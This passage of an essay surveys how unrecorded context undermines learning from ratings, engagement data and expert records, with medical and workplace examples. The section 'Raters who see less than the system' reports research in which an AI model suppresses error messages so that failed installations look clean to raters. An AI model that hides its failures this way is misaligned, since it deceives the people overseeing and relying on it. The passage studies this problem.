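People who rate a chatbot's answers have often written the questions too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that hidden context can then act as a confounder, affecting both which comparisons get made and how they turn out. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions than other people and like detailed answers full of jargon. A model trained on their ratings could learn to answer specialised questions with jargon, even when a worried patient asks them.

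Storing the missing context may not be enough to fix this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the relabelled Anthropic data and told their models whether each rater was judging helpfulness or harm. They then varied how often the rater's aim matched the type of question. When the two always matched in training, all three models were less than 55 percent accurate on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50 percent. The training data included no one judging a harmful request for helpfulness, so the models couldn't separate the effect of the aim from that of the question. A model trained to ignore signs of the question type did best when a few mismatched cases were available. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar would rather change how developers collect the data, ideally by assigning questions to raters at random.

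Features of the answers can also be correlated with each other. In another of their experiments, the true preference depended on an answer's truthfulness and on how well it followed instructions. When the two had a correlation of 0.6 in training, accuracy was 68 percent on similar data but 60 percent on data where the correlation was negative. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset from which they drew these examples.

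Methods that try to learn only the real causes of a preference have had modest success so far. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), one such method improved a language model's accuracy on maths problems by 1.5 percent in familiar tests and 1.1 percent in unfamiliar ones. Even a better method can't supply facts about the rater that the text doesn't contain. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists emotions, social norms and "individual baselines" among the hidden factors in preference data, and argues that no simple prompt can fully encode them.

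### Reasons and replies

Some researchers record a reason with each choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated robot pushes an object. In the training data, the floor is always blue in the preferred attempt and grey in the rejected one. The choices alone are therefore equally consistent with a preference for blue floors and a preference for completed tasks, and a stated reason can distinguish the two. The reasons came from simulated users, who were generally more likely to cite the factor that mattered most.

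Evidence that reasons help more than other techniques is weaker. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three people compared the behaviour of trained systems without knowing which was which. Adding reasons to the training raised the preference score from 33 to 65 percent in one setting and from 23 to 67 percent in another. But a regularisation term that used no reasons raised it to 68 and 82 percent, and adding reasons as well brought no further gain.

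The source of the reasons also matters. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used GPT-4o to guess the reasons behind more than 18,000 choices after people had made them. From the question, the two answers and the choice, GPT-4o could infer that a user liked the shorter answer, but not that the user was reading on a phone at a bus stop. In a 2025 study, OpenAI instead had participants rank four answers, explain their choices and write their own scoring criteria. OpenAI's CoVal dataset contains criteria of this kind for questions on which people's values differ. Raters' own explanations can include context that no model could guess, but only if the raters noticed it and could put it into words.

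Chat logs already contain some of this information, because dissatisfied users often reply. For example, someone who asked for a pasta recipe may add that it should be vegan. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of such replies improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, are more optimistic. They had models revise unsatisfactory answers from real chats, with or without seeing the user's reply. A large model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with the reply and 70 percent without it, and a small model in 53 percent with it and 26 percent without. This comparison somewhat favours revisions made with the reply, because a revision counted as a fix if it addressed what the reply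 had said. The automatic judge of the fixes also agreed only weakly with a human check on the real chats. They got firmer results by planting errors in good answers, so that they knew what a correct revision had to change. In that test, seeing the reply raised the large model's success rate from 86 to 96 percent and the small model's from 43 to 78 percent.

They think earlier studies underrated replies because of how those studies compared the revisions. When only the revision made with the reply had fixed the problem in a real chat, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34 percent of the time for the large model. The judge saw the question but not the reply, so it lacked the information that had made the revision better.

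Much of what users add applies only to them. An AI model classified 48 percent of the critical replies as reasons to change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. The request for a vegan recipe is among the rest. The chatbot should follow it in that user's next answer, but a company that trained on it without the context would teach the chatbot to leave out the cheese for everyone.

### Raters who see less than the system

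Raters can also lack information that the system has. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log of its work. The assistant can add a short command that suppresses error messages. If an installation then fails, the log doesn't show the failure, and the rater may assume that the assistant never tried it.

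With some invented values, suppose that skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −7 because the user won't know to fix it. Lang and colleagues assume that raters judge what they see by its average value over what they think may have happened:

$$\text{apparent value}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Here $o$ is what the rater sees, $s$ is what may have happened, $B$ is the rater's belief and $G$ is the true value. A rater who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a silent log conceals a failure values the log at −0.7. This is higher than −5, so training rewards the assistant for hiding its errors. Training would stop rewarding this only if raters put the chance above about 71 percent.

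Suspicious raters cause the opposite problem. An assistant may produce long logs that nobody wants to read, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step. They call this fault *overjustification* and the earlier one *deceptive inflation*. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any behaviour RLHF settles on that isn't truly the best must show at least one of the two.

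The learner needs to know what the rater saw and how the rater interpreted it. For example, it needs to know that the nurse never opened the blood result. Storing more facts about the case wouldn't help, because the system already has them. Lang and colleagues gave the learner a correct model of the rater's beliefs in four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The learner found the best behaviour in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

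Even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs, a learner may be unable to determine the right answer. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, the learner can infer only the average value of the two cases from ratings. It might then conclude that suppressing errors is good in itself. Raters' beliefs are also hard to know and differ from person to person. A more direct remedy is to show the rater more, at least for some comparisons, but this takes a lot of work when a log runs to thousands of lines.

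### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies seldom ask for ratings. Their systems mostly choose posts and videos by predicting clicks, likes and viewing time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares these companies to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and can't tell whether the guest wants more or hopes the host will take the bowl away.

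In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's wishes count as what the user really wants. After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability $q$. The impulsive side moves on to the next item with probability $p$, whatever the reflective side wants. Each item that the reflective side wants is worth $v$ on average, and each item viewed costs $W$, the value of doing something else. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items viewed is

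$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the expected net benefit is

$$\frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

With $v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$, different kinds of content give these results:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As hard to stop as the user will put up with | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

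Both of the middle changes lengthen the session from five items to six, but one helps the user and the other harms them. A company that records only session length can't tell the two apart. If it keeps making the content harder to stop watching, sessions grow steadily longer until the user gets no benefit from them. If it goes any further, the user quits and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the company wants to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from misreading users' behaviour. Content that is hard to put down may also be more worthwhile, in which case engagement and benefit can rise together for a while.

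Siding with the reflective self is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't supply such assumptions. Asking users is one way to check it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

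People rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement did carry a little information about what they wanted. But they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also picked tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so an analyst with only the usage data would have concluded that users liked its political choices too.

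Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person had said about them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because people had turned down tweets from the other side and attacks on their own side. Hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. The re-ranking was exploratory and limited to a very small set of tweets. The algorithm had already chosen about half of them for engagement, so the set may have included few civil tweets from the other side.

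## Ways to get unrecorded knowledge into the data

Milli and colleagues found out what Twitter users wanted by asking them. Hospitals and companies can ask their experts too, but answering takes time, people may answer differently once the answer has consequences, and some cues are hard to put into words. How much these problems matter depends on whether the expert has to give a number, explain a past decision, label examples, or work as usual while a machine records them.

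### Asking for a number

Experts can often put a number on an impression they can't explain, as the Mayo nurses did when they scored their worry. Surgery is a convenient place to test such numbers because researchers can check a predicted operating time soon afterward. In *Predicting Pediatric Surgical Durations* (2016), models that used only electronic records predicted the length of children's operations about as well as experts did. Models that also used surgeons' input did significantly better than either. Ibrahim and Kim found something similar in *Is Expert Input Valuable?* (2019), where models that combined physicians' forecasts with hospital data did best. Simple corrections to the physicians' forecasts worked about as well, so much of the physicians' error was probably systematic.

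In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking experts how much an algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that they have and it doesn't use. A surgeon asked for a whole forecast would also have to weigh all the information the algorithm already uses, such as the patient's age, and she may weigh it differently from one day to the next.

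A simplified version of their argument shows why this helps. Suppose the surgeon knows about scarring that isn't in the file. Let $m$ be the algorithm's forecast and $q$ the true effect of what only she knows. Let $e_r$ be her random error in weighing the recorded facts, and $e_p$ her random error in weighing the private ones. Her two possible answers are

$$\text{whole forecast} = m + q + e_r + e_p, \qquad \text{adjustment} = q + e_p$$

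Subtracting $m$ from the whole forecast doesn't remove $e_r$. If $q$ has a standard deviation of $s$ across operations, and the errors in her answer have a standard deviation of $n$, then the best use of her answer leaves an error of

$$\frac{s\,n}{\sqrt{s^2 + n^2}}$$

on top of whatever nobody could have predicted. With invented values of 20 minutes for $q$, 20 for $e_r$ and 10 for $e_p$, the remaining error is about 15 minutes if the hospital asks for a whole forecast and 9 if it asks for an adjustment. It is 20 if nobody asks. The advantage of the narrower question disappears for a surgeon who weighs the recorded facts with perfect consistency. It also shrinks if she is bad at judging her private information. Experiments supported these predictions, but the participants were students and online workers, not surgeons.

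The narrower question works only if people know what the algorithm has already counted. The child protection agency in *Better Together?* (2025) made this easy by deliberately giving its algorithm only a family's history, so only the staff had information about current concerns. The researchers think this may have helped the staff and the algorithm complement each other. On a hospital ward, by contrast, a nurse might raise her score because a patient is confused, without knowing that the model has already counted the confusion from her notes.

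Experts sometimes have little to add. In a study described by DOTmed, a standard calculator predicted surgical complications with an AUROC of 0.83. Surgeons' intuition was less accurate, and combining it with the calculator left the AUROC at 0.83. This may differ from the result for operating times because a surgeon knows how she plans to operate, but may have little information about the patient's risk of complications that isn't already in the calculator.

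The meaning of an estimate can also change once people act on it. Hospitals use predicted operating times to fill the day's schedule, so a surgeon who wants to fit in another patient has a reason to shorten them. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Intervention with surgeons improves the accuracy of predicted operating room time* (2024), teaching surgeons why they shouldn't change the electronic record's predicted times made schedules significantly more accurate. A model can correct for a surgeon's habit of guessing low only as long as the habit lasts. Worry scores could change meaning in the same way if a high score automatically summoned a doctor.

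### Asking about one case

A worry score doesn't show what the nurse noticed. One way to find out is the *critical decision method*, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. The interviewer asks the expert to describe a real incident and draws up a timeline of it. They then go through the timeline together, and wherever the expert's view of the situation changed, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, suspected and expected to happen.

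Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) used this method with 17 experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care, where early signs of infection are easy to miss. The nurses' accounts contained 70 cues to infection. The medical literature lacked 25 of them, including some about a baby's muscle tone and what the nurses called "sick" eyes.

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same method to study necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40 percent of the babies who get it. She interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals for up to two hours each, asking each about a time they had correctly suspected the disease, a time they had wrongly suspected it, and a time they had missed its early signs.

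Textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones. The early signs, such as a slightly larger belly, are ambiguous because most babies in intensive care have some of them at some point. The nurses had learned to check the baby's chart for a harmless explanation and to look for combinations. One or two early bowel signs made them suspicious. If they saw two or more bowel signs along with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, they usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge.

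A hospital could turn most of Militello's list of cues into a form, but the list also includes "look of the baby", which the interviews did not break down into anything more specific.

These interviews show what nurses say they use, which may differ from what predicts the disease. Testing a cue requires counting how often it also appears in babies who turn out to be fine, and neither study did this. Militello was surprised to find few differences between experienced and newer nurses, and suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn the strategies. It is also possible that both groups were repeating what nurses on their wards generally say about the disease.

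The interviews take hours but only have to happen once. A new field on a form takes time with every patient.

### Can people explain themselves?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know what caused their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers chose what they thought was the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone who was asked denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general theories about what a sensible person would respond to, so an onlooker could often have given the same explanation.

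K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time, but that their reports are much less reliable when an interviewer asks why they did something or waits so long that they have to reconstruct it. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommended having people think aloud during a task without explaining themselves. In 2011 Ericsson and two colleagues combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, whereas asking people to explain their thinking tended to improve it. An explanation may therefore describe a more careful way of working than the expert's usual one.

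The form should therefore have the nurse record what she sees, and analysts should use the data to estimate how much it matters. "He has said three words since lunch" is an observation. "I called the doctor because he was quiet" also includes her explanation of her own decision, which may be wrong even if he was quiet. Similarly, the separate ratings given by Einhorn's pathologists were more useful than their overall verdicts.

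The critical decision method only partly meets Ericsson and Simon's standard. Interviewers ask about particular events, which is better than asking about general habits, but a nurse may be describing a night from years ago and knows how it ended. Having nurses think aloud as they work avoids both problems but is awkward at a bedside, where the patient can hear.

### Interviews that simulate a person

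Some researchers use long interviews to predict how a person would answer questions the interviewer never asked. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a social survey as that person would.

The model chose the person's own answer about 69 percent of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their earlier answers 81 percent of the time, so the model was about 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves. Simulations based only on demographic facts were 71 percent as accurate. The interviews therefore helped considerably in predicting survey answers, but they gave no clear advantage in predicting how people played economic games.

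Later tests of similar simulations were less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 new studies comparing people with their "digital twins", which used extensive data the researchers had already collected about each person. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2. The personal data helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer.

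This method suits surveys because the model can read the whole question as text. A two-hour interview with a nurse might teach a model when she thinks a doctor should be called, but it wouldn't tell the model which of today's patients has gone quiet.

### Labelling examples

Experts can apply a rule to examples even if they can't state it. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes a 2026 project at the investment firm Bridgewater to teach a language model which documents the firm's investors would want to read. For example, the investors considered an article relevant if it was about President Trump's threat of new tariffs on China, but not if it was about his claim to Greenland.

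| Method | Average accuracy on six tasks |
|---|---|
| Leading models, told only what the task was | About 50% |
| Best leading model, with instructions based on experts' advice | 78.2% |
| Smaller model trained on labels that experts had checked | 84.7% |

The column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that better prompts "didn't work" and links this to Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge, but in the figures, advice that the experts could put into words accounted for most of the improvement on the first row. One useful suggestion was to separate relevant articles that were interesting from those that weren't. Labelled examples added another 6.5 percentage points, which may well include judgement that the experts couldn't state.

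The project also saved the experts' time. It first trained a model on labels from non-experts, many of which were wrong. The experts then reviewed only the examples where the model's prediction differed from the label. This review could miss mistakes that the non-experts made consistently, because the model would learn to make them too.

Accuracy here means agreement with Bridgewater's investors, so the result doesn't show that the chosen articles led to better investments. Thinking Machines also sells the training service the project used. Labelling worked because the investor and the model both had the text of each document.

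### Letting machines do the recording

*Ambient scribes* are AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, so they can add to the record without giving doctors another form to fill in. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, one scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10 percent compared with usual practice, while another made no clear difference.

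Scribe software can record a daughter's remark that her father isn't making sense, unless it omits the remark from the summary as small talk, but it will miss his grey skin if nobody mentions it. Doctors can add some observations to the record by saying their findings aloud during an examination, though they are less likely to say "he looks dreadful" in front of the patient.

Cameras can record some of what nobody says, though not smells. Serena Yeung and colleagues (2019) put depth sensors, which record shapes without ordinary images, in an intensive care unit. Their system detected staff moving patients into or out of a bed or chair with 87 percent sensitivity and 89 percent specificity. Detecting these movements is far from recognising that a patient doesn't look right, but repeated recordings of how someone moves could provide the baseline that most files lack.

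A machine can sometimes detect an illness from a different sign than the one an expert notices, so nobody has to describe the expert's cue. Before a premature baby becomes obviously ill with an infection, its heart rate often becomes less variable and dips briefly. Ordinary chart entries are too infrequent to show this. Randall Moorman and colleagues (2011) ran a trial with 3,003 very small babies in which staff saw a score based on these heart rate patterns for half of the babies. In that group 8.1 percent died, compared with 10.2 percent of the others ($p = 0.04$).

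Fear of blame can do more harm when recording conversations than it does with written notes. A nurse who knows that a lawyer or manager could listen to the tape may not tell a colleague about a hunch, so the colleague would miss it as well as the record.

### Employers who want their staff's know-how

Employers have begun similar projects in offices. Meta has recorded employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI agents, and staff protested against the recording. Such recordings capture behaviour in great detail, but a log of someone deleting a paragraph may not include the phone call that prompted it. Other companies recruit outside specialists to produce training data, a business that Rutgers calls the "expert data gig economy". Ford rehired veteran engineers to help train automated quality systems that weren't working well enough, according to the Straits Times column.

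*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin et al., 2026) describes how companies can capture much of this knowledge during ordinary work. Suppose a customer-support worker rejects an AI system's reply and writes one that grants the customer an exception because of hardship. The company can store both replies, use the worker's as an example for later cases, and train its next model to prefer it. But if the worker learned of the hardship from something outside the log, the model may just learn to grant more exceptions.

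The approach works better when the log is nearly complete. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a study of more than 5,000 support workers who received suggestions from an AI assistant trained on successful colleagues' conversations. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average, and the least experienced and least skilled workers gained most. The workers helped customers by text chat, so the assistant could read the same messages they did.

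Workers have a reason to hold back if they think they are training their replacement. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals work through a simulated task from their own field, such as handling an employee's complaint about a manager. Software then turned their answers, reasoning and conversations into a reusable guide. Thirty of the 31 people asked to share their material with human professionals agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 asked to share it with AI systems ($p = 0.026$). The material came from only about an hour's work on an invented case, so people might be more protective of methods they have spent years developing.

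In a large survey experiment, American workers withheld expertise once they knew that data from workplace surveillance could train AI to replace them (Cullen, Li and Li, *Labor as Capital*, 2025). The consultancy Adaptavist surveyed 4,000 knowledge workers and found that 35 percent were guarding knowledge to protect their jobs (Workplace Journal, *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds*, 2025). That survey asked about withholding knowledge from colleagues, so it doesn't show how many people would refuse to train a machine.

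It is hard to tell from the data when workers withhold what they know. If a worker gives the textbook answer but leaves out the trick that makes it work, the log still looks normal. The people with the rarest skills may also have the most to lose by sharing them, in which case there will be the least data on the skills where it would be most useful.

Participants in Song's study expected to be more willing to share their knowledge, especially with AI, if they got credit and kept control over it. Credit is fairly easy to give, but control is harder. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that a company can delete a stored example but can't reliably remove one worker's contribution from a trained model. They suggest recording who contributed each item from the start and keeping personal methods separate from company information.

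Giving workers ownership of their data might help, depending on whether they own it individually or collectively. Workers in the survey experiment preferred individual ownership. In Cullen and colleagues' economic model, individual ownership stops workers from withholding knowledge, but each worker who sells data also strengthens the company's position against the others, and all of them could end up worse off. Collective ownership avoids this problem in the model. In *Creating AI Coworkers*, Cullen is also following a trial that a consulting firm began in July 2026. The firm's employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge, and a randomly chosen half get recognition and promotion opportunities for doing so. The trial is due to run until July 2027.

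### Asking at the moment of decision

A machine that works alongside an expert can ask about a particular patient instead of relying on whatever the record happens to contain. The invented ward shows when this is worth the trouble. As before, suppose that preventing one deterioration is worth 100 times the burden $c$ of calling a doctor. A machine with only the vital signs does best by calling for everyone, which leaves 4 percent of patients to deteriorate and has an average cost per patient of

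$$c + 0.04 \times 100c = 5c$$

If the machine first asks the nurse whether the patient is his usual self, and calls only when he isn't, the cost is

$$0.25c + 0.04 \times 100c + k = 4.25c + k$$

where $k$ is the burden of answering. Asking is therefore worthwhile if $k$ is less than $0.75c$. If a call takes up 20 minutes of staff time, the question can take up to 15. But this assumes that the nurse answers accurately and that somebody knew which question to ask. A list of questions is little help with a cue that nobody foresaw, such as Meehl's broken leg.

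Corrections take less of the expert's time, because she speaks up only when the machine is wrong, but they also contain less information. Suppose the nurse overrules the machine about the talkative man who has gone quiet. His file still looks like everyone else's, so a machine that learns from the correction becomes slightly more likely to call a doctor for every patient. When she doesn't correct the machine, she may agree with it or may not have looked. Developers also need to check corrections against outcomes, since the bail judges' overrides did harm on average.

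A machine can instead hand some cases over to a person. In research on *learning to defer*, it typically does this when

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{expert}} \mid x] + k < \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{machine}} \mid x]$$

where $L$ is the harm from mistakes and $k$ is now the cost of the expert's time. The machine has to estimate both sides from the record $x$. On the ward, all patients have the same $x$, so it hands over either all of them or none.

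Real records can usually be divided more finely. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) group cases that look the same to the algorithm, much as ExpertTest pairs them, and use experts' judgement to improve the prediction in groups where experts can tell the cases apart. In one X-ray test, such groups included nearly 30 percent of patients, even though algorithms often beat the experts on average.

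A system that hands over only the difficult cases depends on people staying good at them. A 2025 study in Poland compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the change and 22.4 percent after it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but a similar decline is plausible on a ward. If a machine dealt with every routine patient, a new nurse would have fewer chances to learn what people are like when they are well.

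### Matching the remedy to the loss

| What the record lacks | Most promising remedy | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that staff know and can state, such as a patient's usual state | A short question, asked when the answer could change the decision | Busy staff tick the default answer |
| A remark that somebody makes aloud | An ambient scribe | The summary omits it, or people speak less freely |
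| An overall impression without a clear reason | A number for how far the record is wrong | The number changes meaning once it triggers action or blame |
| Cues that experts use but have never listed | Interviews about particular incidents, then a test against outcomes | Memory is unreliable, and some cues stay as vague as "look of the baby" |
| A rule that experts can't state, when the record holds its inputs | Examples labelled by experts | The model also learns the experts' shared mistakes |
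| Sights and movements that nobody describes | Cameras, or finer readings from monitors | Privacy, fear of blame, and cues that no sensor detects |
| Know-how that workers keep to themselves | Credit, control or collective ownership of the data | Control is hard to keep after training, and evidence from real workplaces is thin |
| A rare fact that nobody foresaw | Handing the case to someone who can see more | The machine may not know when to hand over, and people may lose practice |
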